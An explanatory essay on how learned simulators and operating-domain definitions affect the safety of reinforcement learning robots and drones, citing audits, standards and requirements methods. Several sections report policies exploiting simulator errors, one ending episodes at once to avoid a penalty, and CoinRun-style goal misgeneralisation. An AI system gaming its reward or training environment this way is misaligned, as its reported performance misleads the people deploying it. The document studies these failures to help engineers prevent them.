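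Errors usually have a smaller effect than this in real systems. Dann and colleagues prove a version of the lemma that uses the average error along the policy's own path instead of the largest error anywhere. If the error of 0.001 affects only one step in a hundred and the simulator is exact on the others, the bound falls from 9.9 to about 0.1. Physical errors may also shrink with time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual analysis, in which each step multiplies the existing error by at most a factor L and adds a new one. If L is 1.05, the total after 100 steps can be 2,600 times the error of a single step, but if L is 0.9, it can never exceed ten times that error. In experiments on simulated systems, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found that the prediction error in stable systems levelled off rather than multiplying.

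Feedback helps too, because a controller keeps receiving new measurements. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compared methods of estimating a wheeled robot's position. The error each method built up over 20 steps without measurements had a rank correlation of 0.774 with how badly the robot later strayed from its path. Error in an ordinary replay of recorded data predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.923.

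A simulator receives no such measurements while it runs, since it computes each state from the one before. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured the consequences in a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second. Singh trained some copies of the network to predict each step from the true previous state, and others to predict runs of eight steps, continuing from their own predictions. The data were ten 20-second episodes of walking, and each episode was held out of training once to test the network.

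When predicting one step ahead, the copies that always started from the true state had 10% less error than the others. They had twice as much error as the others after 100 steps, or two seconds, and five times as much after 368 steps. At two seconds, their joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the others. The robot had travelled 1.5 metres by then, and their predictions of its position were off by 0.84 metres, compared with 0.51 for the others. Singh adds that both kinds predicted position less accurately than the crude assumption that the robot keeps its last measured velocity, which was off by 0.45 metres.

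The cause was a difference in how the networks' errors changed over time. In networks trained only on single steps, a small error grew by about 84% per second. In networks trained over eight steps on their own output, it shrank by about a third. The recordings came from a physics simulator and covered one gait on flat ground, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere. But anyone choosing between these networks by one-step error, which ε measures, would have picked the worse one.

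### Training seeks out simulator errors

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between a policy's simulated and real returns. The bound holds for every policy, so it has to allow for the worst case. A policy chosen without using the simulator would probably have a much smaller gap. But training selects policies by their simulated return. A policy may score well because it is good or because its simulated return is too high, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

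Suppose 1,000 policies are all worth 50 points in reality, and a simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will be about 66, so the simulator overrates the winning policy by about 16 points even though it is unbiased. Reinforcement learning selects for high scores more strongly than this, because it repeatedly adjusts a policy to raise its score instead of drawing policies at random. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by abusing modelling errors and corner cases specific to the simulator, which is known as simulator exploitation.

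In a pilot for an audit, Singh trained policies in the network simulator that the robot's researchers had released and in three others rebuilt from the ten recorded episodes, then ran them in a separate physics model of the robot. The policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes. The policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes, although they had earned higher returns during training (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07) and had fallen in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in their own simulators. Their simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the researchers' own walking policy.

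Better prediction did not reliably prevent this. Singh later adjusted the released network in small steps on data from the physics model, producing 18 copies. All 18 predicted the physics model more accurately than the original network at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them gave policies that failed to walk properly.

Dann and colleagues argue that the usual way of fitting a simulator is at fault, because it minimises the average prediction error, while an agent can learn to visit a rare error repeatedly. They propose to choose the simulator by its worst case instead:

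min over simulators of max over π in Π of | J_real(π) − J_sim(π) |

The expression describes a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose simulated return differs most from its real return, and the other changes the simulator to minimise that gap. A simulator that does well in the game satisfies policy-value matching for every policy in Π, including those that exploit the simulator's errors.

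Nobody can test every policy, so Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent acts in the real environment and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the worst gap is at most a constant times the highest return such an agent can achieve. They then train the simulator on the data the agent collects. In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a plane through an opening in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. Data from random movement hardly covered the opening. The error-seeking procedure concentrated its sampling there, and the resulting simulator reproduced the wind.

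The main experiment used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. Each method had a million steps in the "real" environment to learn a simulator. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside that simulator and tested it in the real environment, repeating everything five times. Their method came close to the best possible return in all four tasks. A standard method, which gathered data by pursuing the task's reward and minimised average error, failed in every task except balancing.

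In a separate prediction test on a pendulum task, the method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081.

These are small problems, and the "real" environment was a physics simulator, MuJoCo. A physical robot acting 50 times a second would have to move nonstop for five and a half hours to take a million steps. It would also spend much of that time in regions where its simulator is least accurate. Dann and colleagues say these are often regions that a steady expert would avoid. A drone, for example, might deliberately fly in ways that make it crash.

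### Missing conditions and misleading regularities

The rebuilt simulators in Singh's audit almost never produced a fall because none of the 10,000 recorded moments they were trained on was a fall. A thigh touched the ground in only one. The network that predicted falls therefore had no examples of them to learn from. Even when Singh gave it a true history of the robot's motion, it predicted a real fall within the next fifth of a second in at most 12% of cases. The recording also contained only about 20 combinations of speed and turning rate, and only 12.8% of the combinations that the policies practised were close to any of them.

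Adding data did not solve the problem at first. Singh generated six million more transitions, many from failing policies or random motion, and trained new simulators on them. The policies from these simulators still did not walk, although Singh attributes part of that failure to two mistakes in how the networks learned from the data.

A policy may perform poorly in conditions it did not encounter in training. A more troublesome possibility is that it remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot might be trained to cross roads in a simulated city where cars stop only at red lights. It could learn to cross when the light is in its favour or when the cars are standing still, and both rules would earn the same reward in the simulator. On a real street where traffic has jammed, a robot following the second rule would cross between cars that are about to move.

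In goal misgeneralisation, a policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers intended. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

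The reward in CoinRun was correct, so inspecting it would not have exposed the fault. More training on the same levels would not have helped either, because going to the coin and going right were the same behaviour there. In requirements engineering terms, the policy relied on the domain assumption that coins lie at the right-hand end, which held only in training.

A few exceptions in the training environment may not be enough to break such a pattern. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it there loses at most a thousandth of the average return available, so it has little incentive to learn anything new. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, proves that policies with close to the best average return can still misgeneralise, while policies that come close to minimising the worst regret can't. Regret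 is the shortfall from the best return achievable in a given level. In grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary random sampling of levels, but did not find the ideal policy every time. They also need the simulator to be able to generate levels that expose the misgeneralisation, so a robot trained in a simulated city without traffic jams can't learn about them, however the streets are weighted.

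### Safety measures inherit the simulator's errors

Engineers often add a safeguard that does not depend on the policy having learned the right thing. One option is a constraint during training, such as a limit on the simulated collision rate. The limit applies only in the simulator, so the real rate can exceed it by as much as the two environments differ. With the figures used above, a policy that meets a 1% limit in simulation is guaranteed only to keep its real collision rate below about 40%. The constraint also gives policies another way to exploit the simulator, because those whose collisions it fails to register meet the limit most easily.

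Another option is an action filter, a program that checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. To do this it has to predict where the command leads. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, and its filter brakes as late as it safely can. The stopping distance is

v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator has μ = 0.7, the vehicle needs 7.3 metres, and a filter with a margin of one metre will brake 8.3 metres from an obstacle. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, the vehicle needs 12.7 metres. It will hit the obstacle at 5.9 metres per second.

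No amount of testing in that simulator would reveal the problem, because the filter and the simulator use the same wrong friction value, so the simulated vehicle always stops in time. The filter may even make matters worse. Training behind a filter that never fails gives the policy little incentive to slow down by itself, so it reaches the wet road without having learned to do so. A filter that used friction measurements from the actual vehicle would be an independent safeguard.

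Filters can also contain simpler assumptions. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) gave an agent in a 36-cell grid a rule for avoiding a moving adversary. If the best action leads into the adversary's cell, the agent takes the second-best action. The rule reduced collisions, but it checks only the adversary's current position. The adversary can move too, so a cell that is empty when checked may not be safe to enter.

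Some safeguards are meant to account for the simulator's uncertainty. One version of the network in Singh's audit makes five predictions at once and subtracts their disagreement from the policy's reward, to keep the policy away from states where the predictions are unreliable. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error over 100 steps, but it underestimated their size. The true error fell within one standard deviation of the predictions only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. The correction needed also grew during a run, from a factor of 6.6 after one step to 31 after 100, so no single penalty weight could fix the problem.

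Singh then trained two policies with this penalty in a network rebuilt from the recordings. One stood still and the other fell in every episode. When a policy was trained in a simulator learned from the six million transitions, its simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one during training. The penalty for disagreement outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking, so it did best by ending the episode at once. The penalty came from the same network whose errors it was supposed to catch. Singh also looked for a signal that could detect, during a run, when the network's predictions had become worse than assuming no change. The most natural candidate, a check of whether the predicted motion was physically consistent, was no better than chance.

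*Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) notes that when the reward includes penalties for harm, an agent has to estimate which actions might be harmful, and the decisive action may come well before the harm. For example, entering a bend too fast is an error even before the tyres slide, so a simulator that models the slide incorrectly also gives the agent wrong information about how fast to enter the bend.

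### Deployment changes the environment

A simulator that matched people's behaviour can stop matching it as they adjust to the released system. The Center for Human-Compatible AI calls this exogenous feedback, or feedback from outside the environment the designers defined. In its example, a news recommender learns to maximise clicks. The designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice which headlines do well and write more like them.

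Physical systems have the same problem. The Center suggests that large numbers of autonomous vehicles designed to keep journeys short could crowd out human drivers and disrupt the norms people follow when sharing the road. It also describes a vehicle whose sensors monitor only the road surface, which shifts the burden of avoiding accidents onto pedestrians.

A change in people's behaviour can raise the accident rate even if the simulator models every encounter accurately. Suppose people step in front of a delivery robot on 1% of its trips, and the robot hits someone in one in 10,000 of these encounters, as the simulator predicts. That is one collision per million trips. People then learn that the robot always tries to stop, and they step out on 10% of trips. The rate rises to one per 100,000 trips. The simulator's fidelity is unchanged, but the robot's own behaviour has changed the mix of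 conditions it faces.

Tests that replay recorded human behaviour can't show how one error can lead to others, because the recorded people don't react to the robot. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) examines tests of this kind, which count each error and then continue as if it hadn't happened. In live use, an error changes the situation and may move the robot further from the conditions it trained on. The paper models this by having each error raise the probability of another by a fixed amount, up to certainty. A robot that starts with a 5% error rate and gains five percentage points with each error fails at every step after 19 errors, which takes 71 steps on average. If the rate stayed at 5%, as the replay assumes, 19 errors would take an average of 380 steps. Real people might help a struggling robot, so the model shows how large the discrepancy could be rather than how large it usually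 is.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues tested an agent in a grid environment where one of the adversaries learned to work against it. The agent started in one corner and earned 100 points for reaching the opposite one. It lost one point per move and 100 per collision. Some adversaries patrolled a fixed route of three or five cells near the goal. Another used the same learning algorithm as the agent and earned 100 points for every collision it caused. Over 50 runs of 2,000 episodes each, the researchers found that moving adversaries could badly damage what the agent learned, and that the learning adversary was the hardest to defend against.

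They then extracted a probabilistic model of the trained agent's movements and used PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities for such models, to find how likely the agent was to reach its goal. The calculation is rigorous, but the model comes from the agent's behaviour over 100 episodes after training. An adversary that kept learning would make the real probabilities differ from the calculated ones. A 36-cell grid is much simpler than a street, and few pedestrians or drivers are trying to cause a collision. But a traffic simulator built from data that engineers collected before launch has the same weakness, because it describes how people behave on streets without robots.

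## Finding and stating the operating conditions

Engineers can't compare a simulator with the deployment environment until someone has described that environment. A few lines are enough for a lift, but for a delivery robot someone has to decide which weather, streets, loads and people the robot must handle and which are out of scope. The simulator's builders need that list to know what to model, and the operator needs it to know when not to send the robot out.

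### The operational design domain

Makers of automated cars call such a list the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, which is published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. An ODD consists of the conditions a driving system was designed for, such as weather, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The first edition, issued in 2014, used the term "driving mode", which SAE later dropped because it was imprecise and left out many of these conditions.

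All the conditions have to hold at once, so the military vehicle leaves its domain at dusk even if it is still inside the base. The ODD also matters for SAE's levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself and brings itself to a safe state if something goes wrong, but only within its ODD. Airport shuttles have been able to do this for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 5 vehicle has to be able to drive anywhere a typical human driver could.

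J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements, so an operational design domain (ODD) may include conditions that nobody has tested. SAE International also accepts that a manufacturer may limit an ODD for commercial reasons, so a vehicle may work in conditions that its ODD leaves out. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, requires an ODD to classify conditions hierarchically and list them in a set format. It does not cover basic test procedures for those conditions or how a vehicle should monitor them.

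Aviation has long had something similar in the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the ODD to aircraft components that learn from data. Engineers start with a domain for the whole aircraft and derive from it a domain for each subsystem and each learned model. In the paper's example, a take-off component has to handle altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, but too few take-offs happen below sea level to provide training data. The engineers therefore restrict the learned model to zero feet and above, and the rest of the system must handle lower airfields. A reinforcement learning policy can likewise have a smaller domain than the machine it controls, if another controller takes over outside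 that domain.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a system's declared operational domain central to approval. Its 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within that domain. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component.

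It is also unclear whether Europe's coming rules will cover reinforcement learning. EASA's 2021 draft, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, named it as a type of data-driven learning, alongside supervised learning from labelled examples and unsupervised learning from unlabelled data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which covers data-driven systems, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) mentions that supervised and unsupervised learning are included, but this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning is. The proposal also concerns AI that assists people or works alongside them, so it might not cover a policy that flies a drone alone, however the policy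 was trained. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists extending the technical scope among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

### What an entry has to contain

"Light wind" is too vague an operating condition to build into a simulator or check against a sensor reading. Kaakai and colleagues describe a domain by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, where it matters, how often the values occur. The parameters cover the environment, the machine's own operation (such as its speed or tilt) and its state of health. Health is easy to forget, but a drone's domain should specify whether the drone must still fly safely with a failed sensor or a worn motor.

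For a delivery drone, two entries might look like this, with invented figures:

| Variable | Range | Unit | Frequency | Excluded combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wind speed at flight height | 0 to 10 | metres per second | above 8 on 6% of days | above 8 when the air is below 0 °C |
| Air temperature | −10 to 35 | degrees Celsius | below 0 on 9% of days | below 0 when the wind is above 8 m/s |

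The unit matters because a scaling error can go undetected. Kaakai and colleagues describe one that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The false value is well inside the take-off domain, so a range check doesn't catch it, and the model may produce a control setting for the wrong altitude.

The last column is there because conditions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air, delivers to an address 6 kilometres away and has battery power for 30 minutes. In still air, the round trip takes just over 13 minutes. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows along the route, one leg takes 4 minutes and the other 20, for a total of 24 minutes, which the battery allows. At −10 °C the battery might last only 21 minutes, which is still enough on a calm day. But on a day that is both cold and windy, the trip takes 24 minutes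 and the battery lasts only 21, so the drone comes down before it gets home. A tester who tried every wind speed on mild days and every temperature on calm days would miss this failure.

Giving each variable its own range defines a box, but Kaakai and colleagues note that the real domain is often only part of that box. The domain of their take-off component has five irregular sides. One corner of its box combines an altitude of 15,000 feet with a speed of zero. Both values are in range, but no runway exists at that altitude. Leaving an impossible corner in the simulator wastes training time. Overlooking a corner that is possible and dangerous, like the drone's cold and windy day, is worse. Engineers have to train for such a corner or exclude it. They can't try every combination, since ten variables with five levels each give nearly ten million of them.

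A domain can also omit a relevant variable. The take-off model in the example takes only altitude and Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound) as inputs, not temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. If all the training data came from cooler conditions, the model may respond wrongly on a hot day even when both inputs are within range. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may not detect this in operation, because a monitor can only check the variables it is given.

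### Giving the combinations probabilities

Frequencies raise the same difficulty as ranges. In the drone's table, 6% of days are windy and 9% are cold. If wind and cold were independent, both would occur on about 0.5% of days, but if a third of the cold days are windy, both occur on 3%. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 6%, so the two separate frequencies are little help in estimating how often the drone would face the combination that brings it down.

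Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, writes that risk models often ignore the dependence between conditions such as lightning and storms, which can occur separately but often arrive together and then do more damage. To account for this dependence, Wiesbrock assigns probabilities to the whole domain, starting from an ontology, a structured inventory of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. Engineers divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Each combination of classes is one cell of the domain and receives a probability.

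A realistic domain has too many cells to fill in by hand. The usual tool, a Bayesian network, splits the task into tables that give the probability of each class for every outcome it depends on. Those tables become unmanageable in a large model, and adding one class of wind can mean revising many of them. Wiesbrock's method needs only the frequency of each class on its own and a function describing how one property depends on another. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for the combinations so that they agree with both inputs. For the drone, an engineer would enter the 6%, the 9% and how strongly wind and cold go together, and the algorithm would fill in the four cells. Wiesbrock develops the method on automatic trains, where, for example, tight curves occur on regional lines but not on high-speed ones.

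Wiesbrock proposes dividing the operating conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a cell. If a drone fails more often in gusts than in steady wind of the same average speed, "strong wind" has to be split into two classes. The right level of detail therefore depends on the system as well as the weather. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this division systematically, but holds that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none.

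With these probabilities, a tester can draw cases in realistic proportions or reweight results from a test set that had the wrong mix. The mix can determine the result, as it did with the wet and dry roads earlier. In Wiesbrock's example, two testers of the same program for telling cats from dogs measure 94% and 86% accuracy because one has mostly cat pictures and the other mostly dog pictures. A customer who demands 90% accuracy therefore has to specify the mix, and Wiesbrock suggests using the probabilistic domain model as a requirements document.

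An overall rate is still a poor safety requirement. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equal in size, the average miss rate is about at the limit, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately. An engineer could treat cold and windy days the same way.

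Wiesbrock mainly addresses recognition systems, which observe the world without changing it. A reinforcement learning policy's actions affect what it encounters, so a fixed table of the domain can give the frequency of strong wind but not how often the drone passes within a metre of a branch. The second frequency can change every time engineers retrain the policy.

### Working back from accidents

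A domain model contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Engineers can look for others by starting from the accidents they want to prevent and working out what could cause them. Safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances.

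A neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no separate parts to show in a diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases and tests the whole policy in each one. It demonstrates this on a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest.

The analysis begins with the losses to be prevented, which are death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. Three hazards could lead to these losses: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, does not reach its destination, or can't recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Senczyszyn and colleagues use these hazards to derive constraints, including a minimum distance of 0.25 metres from any obstacle.

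The mission consisted of take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. A single policy learned the entire mission over 20 million time steps. The published results cover obstacle avoidance. In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a point the same distance beyond it.

STPA supplies a set of questions about each action. What if the drone fails to avoid a tree, or swerves when there is nothing to avoid? What if it turns too late, or not sharply enough? For each answer, the analysts look for conditions that could cause it. The framework's menu of disturbances includes noisy or delayed sensor readings, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind. In the demonstration, Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the wind and the arrangement of trees. With a single tree, the drone's results were as follows. The intervals are added here and assume 20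 runs at every wind speed:

| Wind | Successful runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19% to 64% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that do not vary in size.

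Based on the analysis, Senczyszyn and colleagues also added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not published the results of this retraining, so the demonstration shows how the method finds weaknesses but not yet whether its fixes work.

### How good is the 4.5 m/s limit?

The drop in performance between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is probably real. If the policy were equally good at both speeds, a difference as large as 19 successes against 11 would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The tests don't show where between the two speeds performance drops, and the gap is wide because wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed. Setting the limit at 4.5 metres per second is cautious in this respect.

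The 95% figure itself is much weaker support. Nineteen successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%, and proving a low accident rate takes far more runs. The rate is also for a single tree. If a delivery passes ten trees and the outcomes are independent, a 95% rate gives a 60% chance of getting past them all. A 75% rate would give about 6%, and a 99.9% rate about 99%. An operator therefore can't tell from a limit based on these runs whether the drone usually completes its route or usually crashes.

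The tests also did not score runs by the stated requirement that the drone stay at least 0.25 metres from the tree. Without wind, every run counted as a success, even though the drone came closer than that. The analysis defines this as a hazard, so the policy had not met its safety constraint even in the easiest condition tested. A table showing how often the drone came within 0.25 metres at each wind speed would have been a better basis for the limit.

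The policy's proposed domain includes only obstacles that do not vary in size, a condition no real forest meets. The cluster of three trees caused failures in still air, and the published tests do not combine it with wind, although a forest would often have both.

Finally, Senczyszyn and colleagues say their analysis assumes that the simulator is faithful. In simulated wind of 18 metres per second, a gale on the Beaufort scale, their drone still got past the tree in 40% of runs. The drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a research quadrotor that fits in the palm of a hand, so this result is a good reason to check how the simulator applies wind. If simulated wind pushes the drone less hard than real wind would, the real limit is below 4.5 metres per second.

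The demonstration gives only partial support for using the method to find conditions nobody had listed. Wind was already listed, and the tests showed how much of it the policy could tolerate. The questions about late or weak manoeuvres are more useful for finding new conditions, since an engineer who asks why a drone might turn too late will soon think of sensor delay, a dark branch against a dark background or a heavier parcel. How well the questions work depends on who answers them. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee finding every way the policy could fail.

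### Searching for failures

A computer can do some of that search. Bennaceur and colleagues tested their automatic braking system, which failed to brake for children, to demonstrate a framework called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail). REAL searches for scenarios in which the system violates a requirement, identifies what they have in common and then selects what to change.

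A grammar defines what a scenario may contain: an actor (such as an adult or a child), an environment, and a behaviour (such as crossing from left to right). An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar and runs them in a driving simulator. It favours those in which the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes for no reason, so later generations contain more of these failures. The search can find combinations that nobody wrote down, such as a small pedestrian at short range in fog, but it can't find a dog running into the road unless the grammar includes dogs. Bennaceur and colleagues expect engineers to extend the grammar as they learn more.

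Some of the failures are not useful evidence about the car, because a simulator can produce a pedestrian who moves impossibly fast or fog so dense that no car should be driving in it. REAL counts a failure as valid only if the car violates a requirement and the scenario meets separate conditions on physical plausibility and intended use. Other failures are spurious and do not count against the car, though they may show that the stated domain is too vague. Bennaceur and colleagues treated a 50% fog setting as valid because a car might encounter it, and extreme fog as out of scope.

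The valid failures fell into three groups. The car missed small pedestrians, pedestrians who did not stand out from the background, and pedestrians in fog.

REAL lets engineers make repairs by changing the system (S), the requirement (R) or the stated domain (D) in the relation D, S ⊨ R. Most of the experiments test changes to the system. Training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians eliminated the collisions in normal weather and raised successful braking in the 50% fog from 0% to 100%, although the original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. Training on 50 examples of failures brought almost no improvement.

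A larger detector was more accurate, scoring 0.55 instead of 0.47, but it took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. Bennaceur and colleagues blame this delay for continued late braking at short distances. But a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

Changing the braking rule, without any retraining, reduced collisions with children from 100% of runs to 8%. That is 2 runs in 25, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. Under the new rule, the car starts braking gently when the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present reaches 30%, and brakes fully above 85%. In an earlier version, a more cautious setup with a different detector and adjusted thresholds missed fewer pedestrians but caused more unnecessary braking.

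The amount of unnecessary braking passengers should tolerate is part of the requirement and cannot be determined by training. Bennaceur and colleagues changed the requirement to specify different degrees of braking depending on the detector's confidence, and added visibility limits to the stated domain. They report no measurements for either change. No drivers, pedestrians or regulators helped decide what was acceptable, and the study did not compare REAL with an ordinary requirements process.

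In this system, only the perception component learned from data, and a fixed rule controls the braking. The search would also work for a reinforcement learning policy, since it needs only a simulator and a way to recognise a violation. Repair would be harder. Engineers can train a detector on correctly labelled pictures of children, but they usually have no list of correct actions for a policy, so they have to add children to the training environment and let the policy learn how to respond. Since retraining changes the policy, they would also need to rerun the scenarios it had already passed.

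### Narrowing the domain to hide failures

Of the three repairs, changing the domain takes the least work and is the easiest to abuse. Suppose a delivery vehicle fails in 40 of the 1,000 scenarios in a search, and 30 of those failures occur in the 200 scenarios with fog. If the engineers exclude fog, 10 failures remain in 800 scenarios, and the failure rate falls from 4% to 1.25% with no change to the vehicle. A search that excludes fog will also discard any further failures there, so the problem disappears from later reports.

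The relation D, S ⊨ R means only that a system meeting specification S satisfies requirement R if the domain assumptions D hold, so proving it does not show that the assumptions are true. Adding "all pedestrians are adults" to D would have let the original braking system pass many of the tests it failed, but the assumption is false on public streets, so the guarantee would not apply there. An exclusion is legitimate only if something in the real world enforces it. A limit on visibility can be enforced, because a vehicle can measure how far it sees and stop when that distance is too short.

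To enforce an operating condition, the machine or its operator has to notice a breach in time and have a safe response. SAE International warns that some conditions change quickly on the road. For example, a car that needs visible lane markings can use other means to get through a short gap, but prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over when the markings stay hidden for longer. A drone has fewer options. If the forest drone takes off in a wind of 4 metres per second and the wind rises to 9, it has to fly home or land among the trees, either way relying on a policy that failed to get past a tree in nearly half of its runs at that speed. The wind limit for taking off therefore has to be lower than the limit for flying. The simulator also has to include wind above both limits, so that the policy can learn how to get out of it.

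Operators may not respect the limit either. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish the domain that engineers specify from the one in which people actually operate the system. Their example is a take-off component with an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during take-off. Either the design was never meant for cargo aircraft or somebody overlooked a requirement, and the specification alone doesn't show which. Comparing flight records with the specification can show where the two domains differ.

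The frequency column shows how much operating time an exclusion removes. If the wind exceeds the forest drone's limit of 4.5 metres per second for 30% of the hours in which customers want deliveries, the drone must stay grounded for those hours, and the operator will be under pressure to fly it anyway. Anyone reviewing the domain should be able to see that percentage beside the reason for the exclusion, the failures that prompted it and the failure rate before the change.

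## Writing requirements for the training environment

An operational design domain describes the conditions that the real machine will operate in. The people who build its simulator also need to know how closely to reproduce those conditions, and someone else must be able to check whether they have succeeded. In requirements engineering terms, the requirements on D′ (the training assumptions) must be strict enough that a policy that is safe under D′ is also safe under D (the deployment assumptions).

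### Replacing "realistic" with something measurable

The requirement "The simulator shall be realistic" can't be tested because engineers can interpret it differently. For a delivery drone, one engineer may take it to mean that simulated trees look like trees, and another that the simulated drone drifts in the wind as the real one does. To make the requirement testable, whoever writes it has to choose a quantity, the conditions in which it applies, a threshold and a verification method. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends numerical requirements with tolerances and a record of why each derived requirement exists. Without that record, an engineer who wants to change a threshold later can't tell what depends on it.

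Visual quality is a poor quantity to base a requirement on. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested two world models for driving, which are simulators that learn from recordings to generate what happens next. The model that scored better on visual quality was worse at following the actions it received. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a model can score well on visual quality even if the simulated car goes straight on when the policy steers left.

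Oefinger and colleagues want developers to declare what a simulator is for and show that it is good enough for that use. They propose five levels, any of which could be called "realistic". At level 0, the simulated world only has to look right. At level 1, different actions have to lead to different outcomes, though not necessarily the correct ones. From level 2, the outcomes have to match reality within conditions and a run length that the developers declare, and the simulator has to reject inputs outside those limits. Level 3 adds a way to tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the policy. Level 4 adds a measured correlation between results in simulation and in reality. The researchers have not yet tested whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

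Dann and colleagues rightly judge a simulator by how well policies trained in it perform in the real world. Engineers can't measure that until such a policy flies a real drone, so they also need an earlier check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests measuring the simulator's prediction error on real trajectories not used to build it, and reporting the error on extreme values separately, because a simulator can match the average but miss rare bursts. A human pilot or a conventional controller can fly the drone to record these trajectories.

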